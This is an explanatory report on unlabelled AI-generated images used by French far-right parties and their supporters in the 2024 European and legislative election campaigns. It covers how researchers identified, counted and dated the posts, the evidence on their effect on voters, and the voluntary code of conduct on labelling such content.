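# Undisclosed AI-generated images in French far-right campaigns for the 2024 European elections

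## What did French far-right parties and their allies post in 2024?

In May and June 2024, during the campaigns for two French elections, far-right parties published AI-generated images on their social media accounts. The images, which AI models made wholly or largely from text prompts or other inputs, showed migrants, crime, Islam and national decline. Neither the parties nor the platforms visibly labelled them as AI-generated.

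Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections*, written by Valentin Châtelet for the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), was published on 11 June 2024 and covers France, Italy and one Europe-wide party. *Artificial Elections* (Romano, Schueler and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 July by the European non-profit AI Forensics, covers only France but draws on a wider search there. It lists 51 posts with undisclosed AI-generated images, nearly all from Rassemblement National, Reconquête and Les Patriotes.

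### The elections and the parties

France elected its members of the European Parliament on 9 June 2024. Marine Le Pen's party, Rassemblement National (RN), came first with 31.5% of the vote, with its president, Jordan Bardella, heading its list. President Emmanuel Macron dissolved the National Assembly the same day, and legislative elections followed in two rounds, on 30 June and 7 July. According to Desmarais (2024), in *Far-right, including France’s National Rally, use AI to support political messaging*, RN led the first round with about 33%. It fell well short of a majority in the second. In one candidate's leaflet for the legislative vote, Bardella called the two rounds a historic chance to end Macron's "toxic" politics.

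Reconquête, Éric Zemmour's party, is further to the right than RN and competes with it for voters. Marion Maréchal, Le Pen's niece, headed Reconquête's European list (caption to AFP's *French elections : Zemmour, Maréchal, Sarah Knafo meet at Reconquête HQ*). Les Patriotes, Florian Philippot's small party, wants France to leave the European Union.

RN also belonged to two European bodies with almost the same name. The Identity and Democracy Party (ID Party) was a Europe-wide party made up of national parties, including RN and Italy's Lega, and it campaigned under its own name. The Identity and Democracy group (ID group) was those parties' bloc in the European Parliament; Agence Europe's *Rassemblement National launches its campaign* (2024) places RN in the group in March of that year. The ID Party signed a voluntary code of conduct on AI-generated content in April, although Desmarais names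 the group as the signatory.

It matters who posted each picture. A party is responsible for its official accounts and any campaign it runs under another name, but not in the same way for what a supporter posts on X.

### Rassemblement National and L'Europe sans eux

RN had encouraged its candidates to use AI before the campaign began in earnest. The news channel BFMTV, whose report Desmarais summarises, found that RN candidates had received training since January 2024, including in how to use ChatGPT. The training booklet suggested using AI to make campaign posters and find arguments for debates. The booklet is evidence of a party policy, but not of who made any particular image or with what tool.

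Most of RN's AI-generated images appeared under the name of its campaign L'Europe sans eux ("Europe without them"), which had its own website, social media accounts and a hashtag for X, Instagram and TikTok. "Them" meant Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Romano and several partner organisations had found the images in an earlier investigation with the Digital Methods Initiative at the University of Amsterdam, and concluded that the party itself had initiated the campaign. DFRLab also credits RN with creating the website.

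The site hosted petitions illustrated with at least three AI-generated images, on the EU's "contempt for peoples", "massive immigration" and "promotion of the hijab". The campaign also shared posters about the same grievances on social media. Most of the AI-generated posters showed Macron and von der Leyen and blamed them for the energy crisis, immigration and the supposed Islamisation of the country. One poster read "Stop à l'immigration massive" ("Stop mass immigration"). Another read "La submersion migratoire, c'est eux !", roughly "The flood of migrants is their doing!". The French far right often uses the word *submersion*, which likens immigrants to a rising sea.

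The campaign also criticised Macron on defence. After he raised the possibility of sending French troops to Ukraine, L'Europe sans eux responded on X on 2 May with an AI-generated picture that showed an armed soldier with the EU flag as a backdrop. In the accompanying text, it attacked the "dream of creating a European army".

Le Monde described other pictures, of immigrants on a beach and of a man presented as an Islamist, according to Kolesnik's *French far-right parties use AI to promote anti-European narratives*, a summary of the newspaper's article for the Ukrainian agency UNN. The beach picture may be the one in a November 2024 Guardian article, reprinted by the Irish Examiner as *How the far right is weaponising AI-generated content in Europe*. That picture shows people approaching a beach on boats, with an anti-immigration slogan across the image. The Guardian's text does not attribute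 the post to a particular account.

RN's main accounts posted less of this material than the accounts of the L'Europe sans eux campaign. Romano and colleagues give the address of every post they found. Post numbers on X and Instagram encode the time of posting, so the addresses also give the dates. RN's official Instagram account shared the "submersion migratoire" poster on 2 May, and its official X account shared it too. The X account also reposted other AI-generated images from L'Europe sans eux. The campaign's account first published all five X posts listed under RN's name, one on 27 May, three on 30 May and one on 4 June.

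The Facebook case is less clear. RN's official page there published a video whose thumbnail was a crop of the main image on the L'Europe sans eux homepage. AI Forensics judged that AI had altered that image, not that AI had generated it entirely, and conceded that the thumbnail did not look artificial at first glance.

RN's official accounts stopped posting AI-generated images after the European vote. Romano and colleagues found none on them during the legislative campaign, when the party was seeking a governing majority. The party's reasons are not on record. One possible reason is that Bardella was pursuing respectability, as La Vie des idées (2025) suggests, but the three-week campaign also left little time to prepare anything.

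### Reconquête's posters and Zemmour's video

Reconquête published AI-generated posters from its official Facebook, Instagram and X accounts, all in a consistent style and with the party's branding. It posted the European election posters late in the campaign, with four appearing on X on 4 June, three on 5 June and one on 7 June, two days before the vote.

The images covered immigration, insecurity in France, limits on free speech, a failing justice system and poor protection for French farming. These subjects suited Reconquête, whose manifesto, *Notre projet pour l’Europe des nations et de la civilisation* (2024), offered 92 proposals to "defend France and the French" and protect European civilisation. Reconquête also generated images of Macron and von der Leyen, so both far-right rivals used the technique to attack the same two leaders. Miazia Schüler, one of the AI Forensics investigators,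 told Desmarais that the French parties' images often had a "hyperrealistic" look, while others imitated newspaper political caricatures.

Unlike RN, Reconquête kept posting AI-generated images during the legislative campaign. On 23 June, a week before the first round, it published three more posters on X and a set on Facebook and Instagram. The party now largely left Europe out of its message, urging people to outvote Macron and calling for stricter enforcement of the law, above all on immigration. One of the new posters carried the line "Stop à l'immigration massive", the exact slogan L'Europe sans eux had used. The two parties were competing for the same voters and the phrase is common on the French right, so the match is weak evidence of coordination.

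Zemmour himself published the most ambitious item, a video he presented on X as "la première vidéo politique française entièrement réalisée par intelligence artificielle" (the first French political video made entirely with AI), as quoted by Méta-Media (2025). Kolesnik, again following Le Monde, describes a series of animated images. Macron stands in a rain of banknotes, surrounded by migrants walking towards a country church. The video then shows the France that Reconquête promises, where a family picnics in a scenic meadow. EDMO's *How the European far-right is using AI-generated content to engage voters*, a joint investigation by European fact-checkers, concentrates on the darker part of the video, which presents mass immigration, "woke" ideology and unsafe streets as results of Macron's presidency.

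The video's exact date is uncertain, but Zemmour used it to ask for votes for Reconquête in the parliamentary elections, which suggests it dates from the weeks after the dissolution of 9 June. It is not among the 51 posts listed by AI Forensics, because the investigators examined the parties' official accounts, not those of individual politicians, and concentrated on still images. The list therefore omits what may be the campaign's best-known piece of AI content. The video is also one of the few pieces whose author openly said how he had made it.

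### Les Patriotes and its supporters' pictures

Les Patriotes used AI images differently from its two larger rivals. Romano and colleagues found that its official X account repeatedly reposted AI-generated images from other users, but they found no AI posters with the party's own branding. An X user called FrexiToni made some of the images, and the makers of others are unknown. All of them carried messages against the EU or for "Frexit", a French exit from it, along with calls to join the "bloc souverainiste", the camp of those who want France to leave.

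The nine posts on the list date from between 18 and 27 June, five of them from 25 June. None therefore belongs to the European campaign, although they were about leaving the EU. Four came from a single supporter's account.

The party's account also reposted a picture from the account of its leader, Philippot. This blurs the line between party and supporters, since such a post is hard to describe as a fan's initiative, whoever made the picture. According to Romano and colleagues, this kind of reposting builds a sense of community among like-minded users. It also gives a small party campaign pictures to show its followers without having to produce any.

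Outside the far right, the investigators found only isolated cases of AI-generated images. L'Alliance Rurale, a party that campaigns for the countryside, posted one of angry farmers. Another appeared briefly in a video about who might become prime minister if the left won, which was linked to the centre-right Union des Démocrates et Indépendants.

### The ID Party's French site and independent accounts

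RN's European allies had started earlier. The ID Party had been publishing AI-generated images since at least autumn 2023, and DFRLab identified dozens of them, made with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, two image generators. The images showed migrants "invading" the EU, tractors at farmers' protests and unflattering depictions of European politicians. In Italy, Nazari and De Sessa (2024), in *Salvini and Lega’s electoral campaign uses non-watermarked AI images*, counted 19 posts with such images by Lega and its leader Matteo Salvini between 22 May and 9 June. Germany's AfD has also used similar images.

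In France, the ID Party used a website, idecrypte.eu, to offer posters for sympathisers to share. At least three of the posters used AI-generated images of migrants to urge members of the European Parliament not to vote for the EU's migration pact, and the party shared them on X, Facebook and Telegram. The party also paid for Facebook advertisements in France. One video, first posted on Telegram and X on 20 October 2023, claimed that Europe was "facing an alarming migration crisis" and contained nine AI-generated images of migrants, EU flags and institutions, protests and explosions. It came out months before the video that Zemmour claimed as a first. His claim may still hold, because it was about a video made entirely with AI, and DFRLab does not report that the earlier video was.

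DFRLab also found a technical connection between idecrypte.eu and RN. According to the lookup service host.io, the two organisations' websites shared an IP address, the number that identifies a server on the internet, and one site linked to the other. A shared server would not be surprising, since RN was a member of the ID Party. The connection suggests that the two shared some technical arrangements in France, but it does not show that RN staff made the ID Party's posters, because hosting companies often put unrelated sites on a single address.

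Other material came from groups and individuals with no established party affiliation. Reprenons le contrôle ("Let's take back control"), which DFRLab calls a far-right political movement, posted AI-generated images of Macron dressed as Abraham Lincoln and of von der Leyen wearing the EU flag as a hijab. The movement's website offered these and many other AI images for visitors to share. The hijab image echoes the petition on L'Europe sans eux, but this similarity does not mean the movement is part of RN.

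A separate effort on X targeted Valérie Hayer, who led the European list of Macron's camp. Hostile accounts turned her campaign slogan, "Besoin d'Europe" ("Need for Europe"), into the hashtag #BesoinDeGuerre ("Need for war") and also used #HayerLaGuerre ("Hayer the war"). They accused her of responsibility for the war in Ukraine and of pushing for more arms deliveries. The most prominent of these accounts, @UrticaUrtica, illustrated its attacks on Macron's party, Renaissance, with AI-generated images. In its two most widely shared posts, the account accused the party of sending soldiers to Ukraine while neglecting poverty, health care, violence and falling school standards. At least once, somebody also displayed the user's posters offline, in public. DFRLab treats @UrticaUrtica as an individual and reports no tie to a party. The posts helped the far right by attacking its main opponent, but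 this connection is looser than the one between RN and L'Europe sans eux.

Supporters of Bardella also used AI-generated music. The TikTok account @rn.musique set concert footage to an AI-generated song in his honour. It posted two versions, apparently on 19 May, and labelled the longer one as made with AI but not the shorter one, "Bardella our King". The account also seems to have altered footage of a 1998 Celine Dion concert so that she appeared to be performing for Bardella. Despite the account's name, DFRLab does not describe it as an RN account.

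In April, users claiming to be nieces of Marine Le Pen campaigned for RN online. DW's *Fact check* (2024) exposed them as fakes built on AI-generated imagery. This deception was cruder than RN's posters, which viewers knew came from a party. It relied on viewers believing in people who did not exist.

Independent accounts kept posting AI-generated images after RN's official accounts had stopped. After the first round on 30 June, extreme-right users on X celebrated with AI-generated pictures of Marine Le Pen as the country's saviour. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, collected these pictures. They used the Eiffel Tower to represent France, and showed Le Pen as its only defence against a "Muslim invasion" and every other politician as an accomplice. The users repeated the same few symbols in various styles.

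## How were the images identified and counted, and did they affect voters?

AI Forensics' figure of 51 posts comes from a search of one official account per party on each platform. It is a good guide to which parties used AI-generated images on their main accounts, but not to how many images circulated or how many people saw them. Nobody has counted all the AI-generated images that parties, movements and supporters posted during the two campaigns.

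### How AI Forensics searched

Romano and colleagues started with a list of 38 French parties and coalitions. They followed the links on each one's website to its social media, keeping one account each on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn. This produced 138 accounts, a few of which appear twice. For example, the Greens are listed under both an old name and a new one, with the same accounts. The team examined what the accounts and websites published between 1 May and 28 June 2024. That period ended two days before the first round of the legislative elections, so the search did not cover the run-up to the second round.

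The investigators first collected any post that looked suspicious, using written guidelines on the visual signs of AI generation. Three of them judged the material independently and discussed the borderline cases. They then checked it with three tools: InVID, a toolkit for verifying images and videos; TrueMedia.org, which offered AI detection; and Google Lens, which searches the web for similar pictures and can show where an image appeared before. They listed a post only if their own judgment matched the results from all three tools, and left out images they suspected but could not prove were AI-generated.

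Such a strict rule reduces the risk of wrongly accusing a party, but it also misses more AI-generated images. Kruschinski and Votta (2026) tested Sightengine, a leading commercial detector, for their study of the 2025 German federal election, *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*. They used 2,115 images, of which 563 were AI-generated. At the threshold they first tried, the detector missed about 30% of the AI-generated images. A looser threshold cut this to about 18% but nearly doubled the number of images that people had to check. The researchers suspect that slogans and logos in the foreground interfere with detection. Many of the French posters had both.

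The order of the steps also affects which images a search finds. In Germany, the software scanned every image, and human coders then checked those it had flagged. AI Forensics started with human judgement, so it didn't run the tools on images realistic enough to avoid suspicion. Its list therefore probably over-represents images that look artificial.

### The 51 posts

The search found 51 posts containing 25 different images. All of them were on Facebook, Instagram or X.

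| Party | Facebook | Instagram | X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconquête | 11 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| Les Patriotes | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Rassemblement National | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| L'Alliance Rurale | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Union des Démocrates et Indépendants | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 26 | 51 |

The three far-right parties account for 49 of the 51 posts. Reconquête alone has 33, but these seem to be eleven posters published three times each. Each of its eleven Instagram posts followed one of its eleven X posts within seven minutes, which suggests that its staff published the same posters on one platform after another. Counted this way, Reconquête's total is not much higher than that of Les Patriotes, which shared nine posts.

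The list contains two small errors. One Facebook link appears twice under Reconquête's name, so there are only 50 distinct links. This is probably a copying error, and the duplicate may have replaced a real eleventh Facebook post, since the party has eleven posts on each of the other two platforms. L'Alliance Rurale's Instagram post dates from 4 April, almost four weeks before the study period began. Without the repeated link and the early post, 49 remain.

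The five X entries for Rassemblement National (RN) are all reposts from the campaign account L'Europe sans eux, and Romano and colleagues did not count that account's other posts. The list therefore omits the soldier image of 2 May, which DFRLab found had more views on X than any other post from the campaign. RN's only Facebook entry, the video thumbnail, fits poorly in a study meant to focus on images made entirely with AI.

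Reposts are common elsewhere on the list too. All nine of the Les Patriotes links lead to other people's accounts, including Philippot's, and so does the only link for the Union des Démocrates et Indépendants. Altogether, 15 of the 26 X entries are reposts. Reposting an image is still a campaign decision, but it is not evidence that the party made the image.

### Dating the posts

The published list gives no dates, but anyone can work them out from the links. Every X address ends in a long post number, and most of that number is a clock reading. The last 22 binary digits serve other purposes. Removing them, which programmers call shifting right by 22 bits, is the same as dividing by 2²² (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder. The result is the number of milliseconds since a starting point in November 2010. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 converts this to the usual computer count, which starts at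 the beginning of 1970:

time in milliseconds = ⌊post number ÷ 2²²⌋ + 1,288,834,974,657

The earliest Reconquête post on the X list has the number 1797979669180174756. Dividing by 2²² and dropping the remainder gives 428,671,757,979. Adding the constant gives 1,717,506,732,636 milliseconds, or 13:12:12 UTC (15:12 in Paris) on 4 June 2024.

The same calculation for all 26 X links in the list by Romano and colleagues gives these dates:

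| Party | Posts on X | Date of the original post |
|---|---|---|
| Rassemblement National | 5 | 27 May to 4 June |
| Reconquête | 8 | 4 to 7 June |
| Reconquête | 3 | 23 June |
| Les Patriotes | 9 | 18 to 27 June |
| Union des Démocrates et Indépendants | 1 | 26 June |

For reposts, the number gives the date of the original, which the party may have shared later. With that caveat, 13 of the 26 X posts date from before the European vote of 9 June and 13 from after it, too late to have influenced the election.

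Instagram addresses work in a similar way. The code in the address is a number written in letters, digits and two symbols. Shifting that number by 23 bits and adding a different constant, 1,314,220,021,721, gives the post's date. This method dates the L'Alliance Rurale post to April and shows that the dates of Reconquête's Instagram posts line up with those of its posts on X.

### What the search left out

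AI Forensics searched party accounts and left out the personal accounts of most candidates and leaders, though not entirely consistently. For Debout la France, a small nationalist party, it used the Facebook and Instagram pages of the party's leader, Nicolas Dupont-Aignan, but it did not search Zemmour's own accounts. It also left out supporters' posts unless a party reposted them. Salvatore Romano, who led the research, told Desmarais that the findings were "just the tip of the iceberg".

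For the German study, which used a wider search, Kruschinski and Votta collected 68,994 posts from more than 5,000 accounts, including those of candidates and local branches, over the four weeks before the vote. They confirmed AI-generated images or videos in 945 posts, which is many more than 51 but only 1.4% of the total. The share was about 7% for the far-right AfD and about 0.3% for each of the mainstream Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens.

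Romano and colleagues do not give the total number of posts they examined, so the percentage of French posts containing AI-generated images cannot be calculated from their figures. The figures show that Reconquête used such images repeatedly and that most parties' official accounts showed little or no sign of them, but not how large a part the images played in any party's campaign. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) applies the same method to the 2026 municipal elections but covers a different selection of parties, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

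### How many people saw the images?

Romano and colleagues recorded likes and shares, but their published list gives only the party, platform and link for each post. Most of the available audience figures come from DFRLab, and they vary widely depending on what they measure.

The largest figure is the estimated reach of the hashtag #LEuropeSansEux, 4.12 million users. DFRLab obtained it using Meltwater Explore, a social media analytics tool, and also counted nearly 14,000 mentions of the hashtag on X. But the most-viewed post, the soldier image, had a little over 7,000 views when DFRLab published its findings on 11 June, so the hashtag's estimated reach was almost 600 times that number.

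The gap is understandable because estimates of reach usually measure how many people could have seen a post, based largely on the accounts' follower counts, rather than how many saw it. The hashtag figure also covers every post that used the hashtag, whether or not it contained an AI-generated image. The view count is therefore the better guide to the images' audience, and it is small. The five L'Europe sans eux posts on AI Forensics' list presumably had even fewer views, although RN reposted them.

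AI-generated images could reach far more people when a more popular account posted them. In Italy, a picture of a pregnant man that Matteo Salvini posted on X on 22 May had 612,000 views, far more than any French party image in DFRLab's findings.

Paid advertising added a modest audience. The ID Party's video about a "migration crisis" reached 29,406 people on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's public ad library. The video dated from October 2023, so some of them may have seen it months before the European campaign.

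AI-generated music may have spread more widely than the posters. The TikTok account @rn.musique had received more than 1.3 million likes across 62 posts, though some of those posts had no AI content. Its unlabelled song about Bardella also appeared in more than 120 other TikTok videos.

### Did the images deceive people?

Romano and colleagues call the images deceitful, arguing that they dramatise political issues from a biased point of view, are factually misleading and reinforce radical beliefs. The researchers also read the comments under each post to see whether users had noticed that the images were AI-generated. They found very little critical questioning and took this as a sign that the public was vulnerable to extremist messages.

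Yet comments by two of the investigators make it less likely that the images simply tricked voters. Miazia Schüler told Desmarais that the average user could clearly see that AI had produced many of them. In New Lines Magazine's *How AI Became the Far Right's Newest Weapon Against Refugees*, Natalia Stanusch said of far-right images from several countries that the team had not necessarily found "completely made-up stories". The images were much more dramatic and negative versions of the sort of picture that people already see in the media. RN's pictures of boats full of migrants are an example.

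These views are compatible if an image can mislead people about the world even when they know it is artificial. Someone may realise that a picture of a crowded boat is not a photograph and still come away with an exaggerated idea of how many migrants arrive that way. But a misleading cartoon or a carefully chosen photograph could do the same. AI adds a cheap and quick way to produce pictures with some of the authority of a photograph. The case that the images deceived people about their origin is weaker, at least for those that looked plainly artificial.

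A lack of comments about AI does not show whether users were fooled. People who comment on a party's posts are often its supporters, and they may notice that a picture is artificial without caring enough to mention it.

Experiments suggest that people both mistake AI-generated political images for real photographs and doubt authentic ones. Kruschinski, Jost and colleagues (2025) found in *Künstliche Intelligenz in politischen Kampagnen*, a study for the German foundation Otto Brenner Stiftung, that people in Germany often could not tell AI-generated images from real photographs. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, 1,800 participants judged AI-generated and authentic images from a pool of forty that favoured either the Democrats or the Republicans, and the results suggest that people tend to doubt authentic photographs.

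People also seem more likely to believe a message when the accompanying image looks realistic. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, showed 212 Americans AI-generated images with false headlines. On scales from 0 to 10, belief in the headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of perceived realism, and 0.29 points higher for each extra point in how strongly the image seemed to support the headline. These are correlations between the participants' own ratings, and the researchers avoided political topics. Still, the results suggest that a glossy, obviously artificial poster is less persuasive as evidence than a convincing fake photograph.

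### Did they win votes, and would labels have mattered?

DFRLab's Valentin Châtelet told Desmarais it was "difficult" to know how far AI-generated content had contributed to RN's success. He thought the images helped the party convey particular ideas, and that parties also used them to shock people until such images became mainstream. Such a gradual change would not show up in the result of a single election.

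The available facts give little reason to suspect that the images had a large effect on voters. RN won the European election but accounts for only seven of the 51 posts. Its official accounts then stopped using AI-generated images, and its vote share still rose slightly in the first round of the legislative elections. The two elections differed in too many ways for this to prove that the images had no effect.

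The Otto Brenner Stiftung study also concluded that the content of a political image affects how people respond more than its AI origin does. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) compared false claims presented as text, as AI-generated still images and as real videos taken out of context. Among their 982 American participants, visual material had no consistent advantage over text. The videos did better than text only on the war in Ukraine, and the AI-generated images did not do better on any topic.

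PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, however, describes a 2021 experiment in which fake videos of politicians damaged their reputations even when viewers found the videos hard to believe. The experiment involved more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The finding may be relevant to the unflattering images of Macron and von der Leyen, although a still poster is very different from a video of someone apparently speaking.

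The evidence is mixed on whether labelling the images as AI-generated would have changed what viewers believed. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, tested the effect of labels in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw twelve posts, mostly political, of which six contained AI-generated or AI-altered images, and judged whether the events shown had really happened. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. *It Works When It Works*, which reports two experiments on political images, found that labels changed people's views of how an image was made, but not whether they thought it was true or how willing they said they were to engage with the post.

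Labels may do little to reduce the French posters' influence, because many of the posters did not claim to show a particular event. Learning that AI made the picture behind "Stop mass immigration" does not disprove the slogan. In the experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), written policy messages shifted participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labelling the messages as AI-generated made no significant difference, although almost all the participants believed the labels. The study did not test images, so it is only indirect evidence about posters.

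Labelling some images can also change how people judge unlabelled ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that participants who had seen some labelled images rated unlabelled ones as slightly more authentic, an effect about a fifth as large as the direct effect of a label. In a survey of 1,354 people, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*) found that labels reduced belief in false claims shown with AI-generated images. But labels also made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images, and more doubtful about true claims shown with labelled AI images. If the platforms had labelled only some of the French posters, the unlabelled ones might have gained a little credibility.

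## Had the parties promised to label such images, and how did they reply?

In April 2024 the ID Party, the Europe-wide party to which Rassemblement National (RN) belonged, joined a voluntary code of conduct that allowed AI-generated content in the European election campaign only with a clear label. RN, Reconquête and Les Patriotes had not themselves promised to label AI-generated images. The code set no penalties, and none of the parties is known to have suffered any consequence beyond bad publicity.

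### A code without sanctions

The code grew out of a European Commission recommendation of December 2023, which encouraged parties to adopt pledges on fair campaigning. The International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance (International IDEA), an intergovernmental organisation based in Stockholm, had already helped to set up a Dutch code on online political advertising in 2021. International IDEA's *Driving ethical campaign standards for 2024 European elections* describes a meeting in February 2024 at which its staff presented the Dutch example to the ten European party families and Věra Jourová, the Commission's vice-president for values and transparency. The request for a European version followed that meeting.

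International IDEA wrote the draft, using the Commission's recommendation, the Dutch code and advice from civil society organisations. It and the Commission then negotiated the commitments with the parties (International IDEA, 2024). All ten party families took part, so the ID Party had a chance to object to the wording on AI before anyone signed.

The result, International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections*, contains 14 commitments. They cover paid and unpaid material, online and offline, so they apply to ordinary posts on X as well as advertisements. The code is voluntary and does not change existing law. It provides for no fines or formal complaints, and does not appoint anyone to decide whether a party has broken it.

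The code relied on publicity instead. It was put online so that journalists, researchers and voters could check whether parties were keeping to it, and the signatories promised to cooperate with independent observers. Von der Leyen, herself a target of the L'Europe sans eux campaign, praised the code in a speech in Copenhagen on 14 May, especially its provisions on the ethical use of AI in campaigns. By then L'Europe sans eux had been posting AI-generated images for at least twelve days.

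### What the signatories promised

Commitment 3(b), the most important passage for the French images, contains two rules. The first bars audio, images or video that "falsely or deceptively alter or fake candidates, officials or any electoral stakeholder", whether or not AI produced them. The second reads: "The use of artificial intelligence-generated content is only permitted when clearly labelled."

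The rule on fakes applies only if a picture shows someone involved in the election and does so deceptively. The labelling rule has neither condition. An unlabelled AI-generated picture of anonymous migrants on a boat would therefore break the labelling rule, however artificial it looked, but not the rule on fakes.

Romano and colleagues argue that the L'Europe sans eux images of Macron and von der Leyen broke the rule on fakes. This is debatable because, although both were officials, a poster that blames them for immigration or high energy prices does not necessarily deceive anyone about what they did or said, any more than a newspaper cartoon does. Critics can make a simpler argument under the labelling rule, since they only need to show that AI made the picture and that the post carried no notice.

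The wording of the labelling sentence does not limit it to misleading images, and the Commission later summarised the commitment as "clearly labelling AI-generated content". A party could still reply that the sentence covers only misleading images because it appears in a list of types of misleading content.

The code's labelling rule required a clear, visible notice, whether or not the image had a watermark, a signal in the file that software can read. The code only encourages watermarks. Some accounts confuse the two. Nazari and De Sessa, for example, describe the use of images without watermarks as contrary to commitment 3(b).

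Several other commitments bear on the French case:

- Under commitment 2(a), signatories were to refrain from discriminatory statements about people because of their ethnic origin or religion. A label would not have excused a poster that did this.
- Under commitment 9, they were to remove "without delay" any content posted on their behalf that broke the code, and report it to the platforms.
- Under commitment 10, they were to promote the code among their staff and encourage their member parties to sign it or observe it.
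- Under commitment 14, they were to review the campaign after the election.

### Did the ID Party sign?

Reports from April 2024 disagree about whether the Identity and Democracy (ID) group joined the code of conduct. Euractiv's *EU parties and Commission sign campaign rulebook against foreign interference, disinformation* (2024) cited unnamed sources saying that the group, including RN, had joined at the last minute on Monday 8 April. But the European Commission's *Vice-President Jourová hosts signing ceremony of the Code of Conduct* (2024), published the next day, lists only nine signatories and adds that ID had declared that it would join. The Brussels reporters Lory (2024), in *New code of conduct aims to ensure 'transparent and fair' EU elections*, and Mangin (2024), in *Code of conduct for elections*, gave a similar account. The Italian news agency ANSA, however, reported that ID had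 announced it would not adhere to the code.

ANSA was probably mistaken. Its story otherwise closely follows the Commission's announcement, even citing the same two commitments as examples, and the announcement said ID was joining. The German news agency dpa also went back to ID for an explanation, and later on 9 April an official told it that the party had signed but had not taken full part in the ceremony. This would explain why the Commission's list was missing a name that day.

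International IDEA's records support the official's account. The ID Party appears on the code's signature page and in the list of signatories in *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024), the web page where the organisation published the text.

Many of the news reports mistakenly named the ID group instead of the ID Party, but membership of either body did not make RN a signatory.

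### Who was bound by it?

International IDEA's web page lists seven national parties besides the ten European ones: three from Finland and one each from Denmark, Germany, Ireland and Sweden. None is French. Macron's party and the French left, like the far right, did not sign in their own names.

Researchers disagreed about how the code applied to national parties. DFRLab treated RN and Italy's Lega as having violated it along with the ID Party, and wondered whether any of the three would face consequences. Romano and colleagues also assessed the French parties' images against the code, without distinguishing parties that had signed it from those that had not. Nazari and De Sessa, who wrote about Lega for the civil society group Alliance4Europe, concluded that the code applied only to the European parties and to member parties that had signed it themselves, which Lega had not done.

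The narrower view fits the text better. The code describes its signatories as European parties "or any member parties signing up to it". Under commitment 10, European parties are to encourage their members to sign, which would make little sense if members were bound automatically.

On this reading, RN did not break a promise of its own when it posted unlabelled images, but it fell short of a standard that its European party had accepted two months before the vote. Nazari and De Sessa thought the same failing by Lega was worth exposing, as evidence that future European elections needed stronger oversight of national parties or mandatory transparency rules. Their argument also applies to RN's L'Europe sans eux posters.

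Reconquête had an even weaker connection to the code. It did not sign, and it is unclear whether it belonged to a European party that did, such as the European Conservatives and Reformists Party. Membership would at most have put it in the same position as RN. Reconquête had the most posts on AI Forensics' list, but it had not promised under the code to label any of them.

The code also covered only the European election. Reconquête's posters of 23 June and all nine posts by Les Patriotes belong to the legislative campaign, so the code would not have applied to them even if both parties had signed.

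The case against the ID Party is much stronger, because it had signed the code. DFRLab found a label on only one of the party's dozens of AI-generated images, and concluded that nearly all the posts violated the code. But the party had started publishing such images months before it signed on 9 April, and those earlier posts did not break its promise. DFRLab does not say how many of the posts came after that date.

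DFRLab presents the ID Party's three posters on idecrypte.eu as published despite the code, but the party may well have made them before the signing. The posters urged members of the European Parliament not to vote for the migration pact, and Parliament voted on the pact on 10 April, one day after the signing.

Commitment 9 partly answers this objection. The code does not directly address older material, but if the duty to remove offending content extended to it, the ID Party should have labelled its earlier images or taken them down once it had signed. Whenever the images were posted, leaving dozens of them online unlabelled through an election campaign was hardly in keeping with the spirit of the code.

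The ID Party had also promised to encourage RN to follow the code. It is not known whether the party did so. The duty to remove content probably did not cover RN's posts, because it applied only to material posted on behalf of the signatory.

### Silence from the parties

Desmarais contacted RN, the ID group, Les Patriotes and Reconquête for Euronews, and none replied. Her article appeared in the week between the two rounds of the legislative elections, when party press offices were unusually busy, so their silence is not an admission. But neither RN nor Reconquête is known to have explained since why it left its images unlabelled. Both could easily have defended themselves by saying they had never signed the code, but that would have meant confirming that the images were AI-generated.

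Zemmour came closest to a public statement when he presented his campaign video as the first French political video made entirely with AI. The announcement told people who saw his post how he had made the video, which is the main purpose of a label, but he was advertising a novelty. Because the explanation was in the text of the post, anyone who downloaded the video could share it without the explanation. A notice within the picture would have remained part of the video.

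The announcement also covered only that video, and Reconquête's posters carried no such notice. Zemmour's openness makes it less likely that the party left out labels because it thought any association with AI would embarrass it. A simpler possibility is that Reconquête mentioned AI when this was good publicity and otherwise saw no reason to. The ID Party's single labelled post suggests that the party knew how to label an image but usually did not bother.

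RN began training its candidates to use AI three months before the code existed, so the party could not have written its booklet with the code in mind. It is not known whether the booklet advised candidates to disclose their use of AI. The code later asked signatories to consider training staff to counter the harmful effects of deceptive AI content. RN was not obliged to do this, but its candidates' training makes it hard to argue that the party was unfamiliar with AI or that only a few junior staff used it.

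### What happened afterwards

Salvatore Romano told Desmarais that AI Forensics would send its report to the European Commission, hoping the parties would face some repercussions. The Commission had helped negotiate the code but had no power under it to punish anyone. Nazari and De Sessa accepted this in Lega's case, and suggested alerting Jourová's office or the politicians who had negotiated the code, and going to the press.

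AI Forensics also included the French findings in a report under a separate EU agreement on disinformation, whose members include online platforms and civil society groups. The report kept the findings circulating but did not give anyone a way to act against a party.

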